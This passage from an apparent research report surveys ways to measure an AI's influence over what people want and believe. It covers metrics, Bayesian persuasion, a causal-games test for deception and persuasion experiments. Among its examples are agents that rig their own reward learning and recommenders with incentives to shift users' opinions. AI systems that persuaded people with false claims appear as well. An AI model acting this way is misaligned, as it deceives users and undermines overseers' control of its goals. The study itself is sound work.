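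A range of alternatives may be easier to defend than a single one. Suppose the upbringings people in her town consider ordinary would leave a girl like her with an interest between 35 and 80, and she ends up at 10. We can say her father lowered her interest by at least 25 compared with any of those upbringings, without deciding which one she would otherwise have had. If she ends up at 50, we can't say whether he raised it or lowered it.

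But the range reflects any prejudice the town has. Suppose nearly everyone there teaches girls that the law is for men, so that ordinary upbringings leave girls' interest in it between 5 and 20. A father who leaves his daughter at 10 seems to have done nothing unusual, while a teacher who raises her interest to 60 has moved her 40 points above the range. A strict limit on influence would stop an AI tutor from doing what the teacher did.

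Lukes was most concerned with situations in which people's wants already suit those with power over them. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that preserving a person's agency may then require intervening.

We could compare the daughter with girls in a country that teaches girls and boys alike. That might show the effect of the whole arrangement, which is closer to what Lukes wanted to identify. It would not show her father's part, because he is one of thousands of people who told her the same thing, and removing any one of them would change nothing. The right country would also be hard to find. Crenson could compare two neighbouring steel cities that were alike in most other ways, but whole societies seldom differ in only one respect, and people who disagree about how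 girls should grow up will disagree about which society to use.

### Using several baselines

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 recommender used both initial and natural preferences as baselines, which they call "hedging our bets". This makes sense when no baseline is clearly right, but the result depends on how we combine the two.

In the student's case, adding the signed figures for the first adviser gives +10 − 10, or zero, which is plainly wrong. Adding the distances without their signs gives 20. But it also gives 20 for the adviser that held her at 50, and 20 for one that let her drift to 70. For any final value between the two baselines, the distances add up to the gap between them. The total therefore can't distinguish holding her back from leaving her alone. (The 2022 paper adds scores for items instead of distances along a scale, so it doesn't have to run into this.)

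Keeping the figures separate is more informative. If the student ended at 20, her interest would be 30 points below where she started and 50 below where she was heading, so only an unusual baseline would fail to show that the adviser had reduced it. If she ended between 50 and 70, the two baselines would give opposite directions for the adviser's influence, and a single number would hide that. However, agreement between baselines is weaker evidence if they share a source. In the town that teaches girls to avoid the law, a girl's initial preference, her drift and the influence of an ordinary teacher could all agree because the town shaped all three.

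### Endorsement and process

Ashton and Franklin (2022) write in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that "causal analysis alone won't cut it". Some users welcome the changes a recommender causes, and comparing their preferences with what they would otherwise have wanted can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A system that kept his dislike at its natural level would have no influence on him by the drift baseline, but it would leave him with a preference he doesn't want.

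They recommend learning people's higher-order preferences, which they call *meta-preferences*. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask her permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers before they buy a ticket. It could also show her the tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her choose whether it acts on them.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could influence meta-preferences too, and we would need a baseline for them as well to find out whether it had. Using meta-preferences could still be an improvement in practice. Ashton and Franklin argue that they are more stable than ordinary preferences: a new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch, but probably not whether she wants to be healthy. If what she endorsed last year is close to what she would endorse now without the system, it matters less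 which of the two we use. They leave the question of how easily a recommender could shift meta-preferences to further research.

The timing of the endorsement also matters. Kanwal and Tran's proposal separately limits how much a person would regret the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end. By itself, that test would have the same fault as final reward. They combine it with the influence budget, so the protection again depends on the baseline.

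People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Ashton and Franklin call preference-change preferences. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste through reading and experience, but object if she acquired the same taste because a company wanted her to have it. This suggests judging how a preference formed, without asking what it would otherwise have been.

The cases without an obvious alternative are easier to handle this way. If the father and the uncle both lied to the daughter about lawyers, both deceived her, even though neither lie alone made a difference. To assess her upbringing, we can ask whether the father punished her questions or kept her from meeting lawyers, without imagining her raised by someone else. A feed that exploits its users' anxieties does so regardless of what another feed would have shown them.

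Judging the process works less well for the town, where parents may sincerely believe what they tell their daughters, answer every question and hide nothing they know. It also requires an account of which processes are acceptable. Some proposed tests for manipulation reintroduce the baseline by asking, for example, whether the person influenced would still have changed her mind if she had known what the influencer was doing.

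Judging the process by which someone was influenced also doesn't tell us how much they were influenced. If two fathers tell their daughters the same lie, we need to know what each daughter would have wanted without the lie to say which father had more influence over what his daughter wanted.

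## Candidate measures of influence over goals and beliefs

Once we have chosen a baseline for the daughter, such as what she would have wanted if her father had kept quiet, we still need a formula to turn the comparison into a number. Several exist, though most concern actions, beliefs or an AI system's own goal rather than what another person wants. We can try them out on the corridor with three doors, this time assuming that B starts out equally likely to want any of the three rooms.

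### How many goals A could give B

Empowerment is the capacity of a channel from an agent's actions to later states of the world. We can put B's goal at the receiving end instead:

$$C = \max_{p(m)} I(M;G')$$

M is what A says, and G′ is the goal B has afterwards. If A can give her any of the three goals whenever he likes, C is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If he succeeds only 60% of the time, and she otherwise picks one of the three at random, C drops to 0.48 bits.

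This formula is this report's own, but other researchers have come close to it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* mentions that empowerment could in principle measure influence over others, but leaves the idea for future work. In 2018, Guckelsberger and colleagues designed a video-game opponent to maximise, among other things, its empowerment over the player's next state, or "transfer empowerment". *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports that such opponents mostly stayed near the player. Transfer empowerment would include C if we counted the player's goal as part of her state.

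Capacity measures A's control over B's goal rather than his effect on it. Suppose A can say only one thing, which always makes B want the third room. This changes her goal in two cases out of three, but C is zero because her final goal doesn't depend on any choice of his. If he could also have stayed silent, C would be 0.47 bits. A father who has only ever had one opinion of lawyers therefore scores above zero only if we think he could have kept it to himself.

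We could measure the effect directly by comparing how likely each goal is with A's influence and without it:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\big|P(g \mid \text{A acts}) - P(g \mid \text{baseline})\big|$$

If A always makes B want the third room, the probability that B wants it rises from 1/3 to 1 and the probability for each of the other two rooms falls from 1/3 to 0, so S is 2/3. Max Harms suggested in 2024 penalizing any change in a person's values. Such a penalty would need a quantity like S, though this formula is only an illustration. Harms's own objection applies to S, since a good conversation about the history of philosophy can raise it as much as a lie can.

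S can also miss influence. Suppose A persuades B to want the second room whenever she wanted the first, and the first whenever she wanted the second. He changes her goal two times in three, but each goal is still as likely as before, so S is zero. To detect the swap, we would have to compare what she wants in each case with what she would otherwise have wanted.

### What B loses by the goals she started with

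Another approach is to ask how often B gets what she originally wanted. For each starting goal g, we compare her chance of attaining it with and without A's influence, and then average:

$$L = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{g}\big[P(\text{B attains } g \mid \text{A does nothing}) - P(\text{B attains } g \mid \text{A acts})\big]$$

Suppose A talks B into wanting the third room with probability 0.6. If B started out wanting the first or second room, she enters that room with probability 0.4, and if she wanted the third room all along, she enters it for certain. Her average attainment is 0.6. Without A it would have been 1, so L is 0.4.

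L would also be 0.4 if A pushed her through the third door with probability 0.6. We can separate the two cases by also asking what B could have attained if she had kept to her starting goal and known the facts. The difference between what she could attain and what she does attain is the part of the loss that goes through her mind. (L and this refinement are also this report's own constructions.)

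| What A does | Could attain | Does attain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pushes her through the third door, 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Talks her into wanting the third room, 60% of the time | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Says falsely that the first door is locked | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

This measure is closer to what we wanted, because persuasion and lies change the gap but force does not. But it also counts a sincere change of mind as a loss. If A honestly describes the third room and B comes to prefer it after careful thought, the gap is the same as if A had tricked her.

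Under this measure, A also counts as helping B when he prevents such changes. Suppose that without A, B would have changed her mind one time in five after looking through the doorways. Her attainment without A is then 0.8. If A talks her out of looking, her attainment rises to 1 and L is −0.2.

### Influence on what B does next

Jaques and colleagues work with simulated agents that learn by trial and error, and give an agent extra reward for influencing what others do. With one influencer, A, and one target, B, the reward for an action a is

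$$c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(b \mid a)\ \Big\|\ \sum_{a'} p(b \mid a')\,p(a')\Big]$$

p(b | a) is the probability of each action B might take next, given what A has just done. The sum averages these probabilities over every action A might have taken, weighted by how often A takes each one. D_KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, in bits.

Suppose A recommends one of the three doors and B always follows his advice. If A recommends each door equally often, his reward is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for every recommendation. If he recommends the third door nine times in ten and splits the rest equally between the other two, his average reward falls to 0.57 bits. If he always recommends the third door, his reward is zero, even though B obeys him every time. The average reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so it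 has the same weakness as capacity. The weakness shows up more often here because the reward depends on how often A actually sends each message, whereas capacity is calculated for the most informative mix of messages.

In the experiments, agents collected apples in two games where each could gain in the short run by not cooperating, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. Groups with the influence reward collected more in total than groups without it. In one game, an influencer learned to move only when going after an apple, so another agent that saw it move could infer that an apple was just out of view. The influencer had changed the other agent's expectations without changing how much that agent wanted apples.

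Jaques and colleagues then let the agents send messages. They argue that influence through messages has to help the listener, who can ignore any message that doesn't. Across 100 training set-ups, the more messages influenced an agent, the more reward it tended to get, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. But the agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence, and Jaques and colleagues say the result may not hold for single encounters. The argument also assumes that nobody can change the listener's rewards. A daughter who has learned to despise lawyers can't protect herself by ignoring advice that doesn't serve her goals, because her father changed those goals.

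The formula also covers only B's next action. If A spends an evening making B want the third room, and B doesn't reach the corridor until a year later, her next action after the conversation may be to go to bed, which she would have done anyway. The formula would then not capture A's influence on her later choice.

*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) measures how one agent's behaviour would change the other agents' estimates of the reward they can expect, rather than their immediate actions. These estimates are closer to beliefs than to goals, since the calculation takes each agent's reward as given.

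### Whether A gains by changing B's goal

A company may care more about whether changing its customers is profitable than about how much it changes them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for this. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what. The diagram includes the agent's decision, D, its payoff, U, and a third variable, X, such as the user's opinions.

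A variable has *value of control* if an agent could do better by choosing the variable's value. Suppose A earns 1 if B enters the third room and 0 otherwise. If A can't affect B's goal, he expects to earn 1/3. If he could choose it, he would earn 1, so control over B's goal is worth 2/3 to him.

But a variable can be worth controlling even though the agent has no means of controlling it. A recommender might earn more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, but it can't change the opinions they arrived with. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an *instrumental control incentive*, which requires that controlling X be both useful and possible. For some alternative decision d, the following must hold under every optimal policy:

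$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X_d}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[U\big]$$

U_{X_d} is the payoff the agent would get if it acted as it does now but X took the value it would have had under d. Suppose B wants the third room with probability 0.9 when A speaks. A's average payoff is then 0.9. If A spoke but B's goal developed as though he had stayed silent, his average payoff would be 1/3. The two averages differ, so A has the incentive.

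If A is paid a fee for talking regardless of which room B enters, both figures are the same and he has no incentive to change her goal. But his talk still makes her want the third room with probability 0.9. The definition deliberately excludes such side effects, so it would miss the influence of a father who rants about lawyers because he enjoys it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the payoff. In their main example, a recommender's posts affect a user's opinions, which affect whether she clicks. The recommender might gain by making her more emotional, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

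A designer can check for such a chain before anyone knows how persuasive the posts are. But the check doesn't show how strong the incentive is, or whether it exists with the actual numbers. It also relies on the designer drawing the arrows correctly.

To remove the recommender's incentive to change a user's opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from her original opinions. The model would have to ignore the effect of earlier posts, for instance by predicting how she would respond to each post if it were the only one she saw. The recommender could still change her opinions by accident, as it could under path-specific objectives.

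Someone who influences another person deliberately, rather than by accident, would act differently if their actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) treats something as an agent if it would change its behaviour in this way. A mouse that turns right to reach cheese would turn left if it learned that the cheese was now on the left. The same test for the father is whether he would stop telling his stories if he found that they were making his daughter keener on law.

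The test needs care with AI systems, because a recommender that has finished learning may keep behaving the same way even if the posts it recommends start to have the opposite effect. *Discovering Agents* recommends including the training process in the test, since training would have produced a different recommender if the effects had been different.

### Finding out a goal or choosing it

An AI system that learns what someone wants while acting on what it has learned can also influence that person's answers so that it learns a goal that is easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that limit this.

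In the running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The child represents the AI system. Success is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker but only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor, because banking is the easier career. The child can choose which parent to ask.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the average goal the agent ends up with doesn't depend on its policy π. In symbols, the following is the same for every π:

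$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions the agent considers possible after h. (The condition must also hold from any point partway through a history.)

The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. The world, μ, must already settle how likely each reward function is to be the right one, so that everything the agent learns about its goal is evidence about the world:

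$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Whether the child's question meets these conditions depends on what the parents would say. The last column of the table is this report's addition.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother / the father | Type of process | How often the choice of parent changes the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, equally likely to be either career | 1/2 / 1/2 | Uninfluenceable | Never |
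| Either career, each parent independently | 1/2 / 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable | Half the time |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | 1 / 0 | Riggable | Always |

In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, the child asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, since asking the father would have been better by either goal.

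A riggable learner may also avoid asking questions. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask either. Without an answer, it gave both goals equal weight, so it pursued the banker's money directly.

An unriggable process can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goals, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. Each goal still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable, but the program reverses them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The measure S likewise couldn't detect that A had swapped B's goals.

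Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose people will write a goal in an envelope an hour from now. If an agent must pursue whatever they write, it can gain by writing the goal itself. If it must pursue what they *would have* written had nobody switched it on, it learns nothing about its goal by tampering with the envelope. This remedy uses a baseline, so it has the problems of choosing one.

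It also has a drawback. Designers would have to work out a great deal in advance because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify as it runs is almost certainly riggable. If the daughter came to prefer medicine for good reasons after the system started, a system that followed the envelope would keep helping her become a lawyer.

Both conditions concern what the system learns and don't cover its effects on the person. A system with an uninfluenceable goal could still talk the daughter out of law, if that served the goal, without violating either condition. If she has no settled view of law yet, there may also be no fact about her preference for the system to find.

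### Changing beliefs without a lie

Beliefs are easier to model than goals because probability theory prescribes how evidence should change them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) introduced the economic theory of the same name, which uses this prescription. In the theory, a sender decides what a receiver will find out, and the receiver then updates her beliefs correctly and acts on them.

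In the standard example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly.

The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to all 30 of the guilty and to 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge hears a result that points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 1/2, so she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty and nobody has lied to her.

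| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts | What the judge learns, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% | 0.28 |
| One that always reveals the truth | 30% | 100% | 0.88 |

By choosing what the judge finds out, the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by up to 60 percentage points, and this maximum is one measure of his influence. The judge's average belief would be a poor measure, because if she updates correctly, it stays the same whatever the prosecutor does. Here she puts the chance of guilt at 1/2 for 60% of defendants and at zero for the rest, which averages to the 30% she started with.

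The column of correct verdicts helps us distinguish teaching from steering. The judge learns something from the prosecutor's investigation, but she decides no better than she would have without it, and all the benefit goes to him. A full investigation would have given her 30 more correct verdicts in every 100. We could make the same comparison for the father who gives his daughter ten true reasons not to go into law and withholds ten on the other side. We would compare how well she chooses, by her own goals, with how well she would have chosen if he had told her nothing, or everything.

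This comparison detects the prosecutor's influence on the judge, which a test for hidden influence would miss because the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed his investigation and why.

The judge's average belief stays the same only from the point of view of someone who shares her starting belief. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study cases where the two sides start with different beliefs. Suppose the judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty but the true figure is 60%. The same investigation then points to guilt 77% of the time, and the judge's average belief rises to 39% because she is learning that her starting belief was wrong.

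An outsider also cannot infer the influence from the verdicts. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), a prosecutor who is new to a court knows only that it convicts 40% of defendants. The share who are guilty could be as low as 20%, if every conviction was a close call and every acquittal was certain, or nearly 70%, if the convictions were certain and the acquittals were close calls.

Kamenica and Gentzkow take preferences as given. If the prosecutor made the judge care less about convicting innocent people, she would convict on weaker evidence, but the model doesn't cover this kind of influence because it changes her goal. The result also assumes that the judge updates her beliefs perfectly. A real judge might overrate forensic evidence, and the prosecutor could then get more than 60% of defendants convicted.

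### A test for deception

Nobody deceives the judge in the ordinary sense, so a separate definition of deception is useful. Ward, Everitt and colleagues gave one in *causal games*, which extend influence diagrams to several agents. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and put it to work. The sender deceives the target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

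1. The sender intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe it.

A researcher can apply all three from behaviour alone. Someone believes a proposition if she acts as she would if she had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently if she had observed that it was false. The sender intends an outcome if he would have been content with another policy if the outcome had been certain whatever he did.

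In their first example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. An enemy can't tell which, and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gains 2 if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If it defends only when strong, the enemy attacks whenever it retreats, and the army averages 2.8. If it always defends, the enemy never attacks, and the army averages 2.9.

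A weak army that defends meets all three conditions. The enemy acts as if the army were strong, but the army itself does not act as if it were strong. The army would retreat if the enemy were certain not to attack, so it defends in order to prevent an attack.

The army sends the same signal every time, so its influence would be zero under the formula of Jaques and colleagues. The definition of deception detects the influence because it compares the army's behavior with an honest alternative, and the army keeps the enemy from learning the truth one time in ten. A comparison with no signal would show no effect, since an enemy that knew only the odds would also hold off.

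The definition can also give odd results because it is based only on behaviour. When the judge convicts an innocent defendant, she acts as though he were guilty, though she thinks the chances are even. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so he seems not to count as believing the defendant is guilty. On that reading, he deceives the judge even though he has reported everything honestly.

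Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents that don't deceive. One method used path-specific objectives to remove the sender's influence on the target from training. It worked for the army, but in a second game the sender could gain only by telling the target something, so without that influence the sender learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues point out that this method rules out teaching along with deception. A second method checked each policy and rejected only the deceptive ones, and it succeeded in both games. Both games were tiny, with a single step and a target whose policy never changed, and the check had to go through every possible situation.

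Replacing "false belief" with "false goal" doesn't turn this into a test for influence over goals, because nothing in the game makes a goal false. Causal games can still represent a change of goal, because a modeller can replace the rule that determines a player's payoff. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) claims that these games can express earlier models of control incentives, social influence and manipulation. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) also lets the modeller choose which players know about a change before they decide what to do, which could represent the difference between open and hidden influence.

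But in their framework a player's payoff rule doesn't depend on anyone's strategy, so the modeller changes it from outside the game. To let A change what B wants, we would have to add B's tastes as an ordinary variable that affects her payoff. We would then have to decide whether B plans by her present tastes or her future ones, as in a DR-MDP.

### The measures side by side

In the table, "constant influence" means that A always does the same thing and it always has the same effect.

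| Measure | Registers a changed goal when options are unchanged? | Separates learning from manipulation? | Sees constant influence? | Needs a baseline? | Needs a model of B's mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity over B's goal (C) | Yes, if A could have given her a different one | No | Only if A could have done otherwise | No, but needs a list of what A could say | Yes, of how her goal responds |
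| Shift in the chances of each goal (S) | Yes, unless the changes cancel out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, of what she wants |
| Loss by starting goals (L) | Yes, if she acts on the new goal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, of what she wanted at the start |
| Influence on actions (Jaques and colleagues) | Only if her next action changes | No | No | Yes, A's usual behaviour | No, only of how she acts |
| Instrumental control incentive (Everitt and colleagues) | Only if A profits from the change | No | Yes, if A had an alternative | Yes, another action A could take | Yes, of what affects her goal |
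| Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning (Armstrong and colleagues) | Only if it changes what the system learns | No, but separates finding out a goal from choosing it | Yes, if the system had an alternative | Not for the test, but for the remedy | Yes, of what she would say |
| Bayesian persuasion (Kamenica and Gentzkow) | No | Partly, by whether she decides better | Yes | Yes, her beliefs beforehand | Yes, of her beliefs and preferences |
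| Deception in causal games (Sahbane and colleagues) | No | Only where the manipulation is deception | Yes | Yes, an honest policy | No, only of how she would act |

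## Experiments on how AI systems change what people believe and want

Calculating several of these measures requires knowing how likely someone is to want something after A has influenced her and how likely she would have been to want it otherwise. An experimenter can estimate both probabilities by randomly assigning people to two groups and exposing only one group to the influence. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the influence caused the difference.

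What the experimenter measures also matters. Suppose an AI adviser talks to the student about law. She might come to believe that lawyers work seventy hours a week, which is a *factual belief*. She might agree less strongly that law is a worthwhile profession, which is an *attitude*, or skip tomorrow's open day at the law school, which is a *single choice*. Or she might still have no wish to be a lawyer a year later, whatever the circumstances, which would be a change in a *lasting goal*.

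The first three changes can happen without the fourth. A student who hears about the long hours and skips the open day may still want an absorbing job that leaves her evenings free, as she always has.

### Persuasion in conversation

Most of the evidence concerns attitudes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In each conversation, one of 19 language models tried to persuade a participant of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

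The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted agreement by 11.8 points compared with the control group, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. Talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.4 points on average, which is some evidence against the common fear that AI systems will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to each individual.

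These figures don't show whether a skilled human could do as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in three experiments with 4,055 people, who discussed ten UK policies by text with either a person or an AI system. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with control |
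|---|---|
| 132 people recruited at random | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting the policy, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

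The AI systems' lead seems to have come from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The lead might therefore be smaller in speech, where AI systems couldn't deliver words so quickly.

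In both sets of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade. The results show what an AI system can do for someone who wants to change other people's opinions, but they provide little evidence about what an ordinary assistant does when a user asks it for help with a letter. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation that many other people would leave.

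### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The 2026 follow-up included 2,782 people, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

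So about six-sevenths of the AI systems' effect had disappeared. The remaining 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote if a campaign reached enough people. They also make it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But plausible values range from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered the follow-up, though they had preregistered the main experiments. The two follow-ups used different models and issues, so we can't combine their results into a single curve of how persuasion fades.

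### Donations

People can change the attitude they report on a questionnaire without giving anything up. In a fourth experiment in 2026, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each talked with an AI system, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or with an AI system about something unrelated.

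The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and the AI system increased it by about 21 pence. The AI system raised more than the canvassers partly because it persuaded more people to give, a difference of 6 percentage points, and partly because its donors gave more.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people who came back another £1 and the same choice. Neither the canvassers nor the AI system had any detectable effect on how much they gave this time. The conversation had changed the first donation, but the researchers found no sign that it had made people more generous in the longer term.

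Even the first donation needn't reflect a new desire. The AI system had instructions to tell people what their money would achieve. Someone who had always wanted to help children, but doubted that 50 pence would make any difference, could give more after such a conversation. In Baumann and Cramer's terms, her aim for that pound would have changed while her underlying preferences stayed the same.

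### Influence without an argument

The people in these conversations could see that someone was arguing with them, but a writing assistant can influence its user while appearing only to help with the wording. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions they expressed both in their posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and in a survey afterwards.

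The first result could mean only that people accepted convenient sentences they didn't quite believe. The survey is better evidence that their attitudes changed, because the assistant wasn't suggesting answers to it. But since the survey followed the writing task, it doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this might happen. Writers using an AI assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the assistant's. A writer may reject half the suggestions and feel in full control, even though the assistant has determined which ideas she considers. This resembles the father who gives his daughter only the reasons against law, except that nobody need have designed the assistant to leave anything out.

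Feeds also influence people by selecting what they see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the order of posts in the feeds of 1,256 consenting users of X for ten days. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic principles, then showed some users more of these posts and others fewer. Seeing more of them immediately made users sadder and angrier. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to running such experiments, also reports that seeing more antidemocratic posts increased affective polarization, meaning dislike of the opposing political side.

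These participants were using their own accounts on a real platform, so the result is better evidence about everyday life than a result from a paid conversation. But the researchers measured how people felt about their political opponents, and someone can dislike the other party more and still want the same job, taxes and friends.

### What a comparison group can and can't establish

In the donation experiment, the AI system's measured influence depends on the comparison. It raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, but by only 15 pence compared with a canvasser. Both estimates come from random assignment, but that doesn't settle which one to use. The 15 pence estimate is relevant if a charity replaces its canvassers with AI systems, and the 21 pence estimate is relevant if it uses them to contact people whom no canvasser would have reached.

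Random assignment also doesn't make the comparison condition neutral. In the feed experiment, the researchers altered a selection of posts that X's algorithm had already made. Participants in the political experiments arrived with attitudes that parents, newspapers and parties had shaped for decades. An experimenter can isolate the effect of adding one more influence, but not the effects of those already present.

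Random assignment can't show whether an influence was legitimate either. An experiment in which an AI system talks people out of a false belief can have the same design as one in which it talks them into one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite examples of both by the psychologist Thomas Costello and his co-authors, who in 2024 used conversations with an AI system to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories and followed up for as long as two months. In 2026 they reported that language models could also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The measure S from the previous section could give the same score in both cases.

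To distinguish them, we need to know whether the AI system's claims were true. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

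The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. People may therefore sincerely endorse a false lesson, which is another reason not to rely on their approval as a test of legitimacy.

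### Signs of influence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025, to find out how often influence like the kind researchers arrange in experiments occurs in ordinary use. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic at the time.

The study calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In its example, she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, subtly pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

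This definition is almost the reverse of POWER, because it concerns what happens to a person rather than what she is able to do. According to the study, she can be disempowered while keeping all her abilities. The woman in the example could still have written a comment expressing her own view. If A tricks B into wanting the third room, the definition can therefore count B as disempowered even though every door is open.

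But to apply it, researchers have to know a person's authentic values, which they can rarely learn from a transcript. The study therefore mostly measures *disempowerment potential*, or signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, such as confirming a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software.

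The study also found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. For instance, some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then wrote that they regretted it and that it hadn't sounded like them.

It found no cases of distorted value judgments, but its method could hardly have detected a successful distortion. The main sign it looked for was a user expressing regret or resentment within the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would have no reason to regret judging by her new ones.

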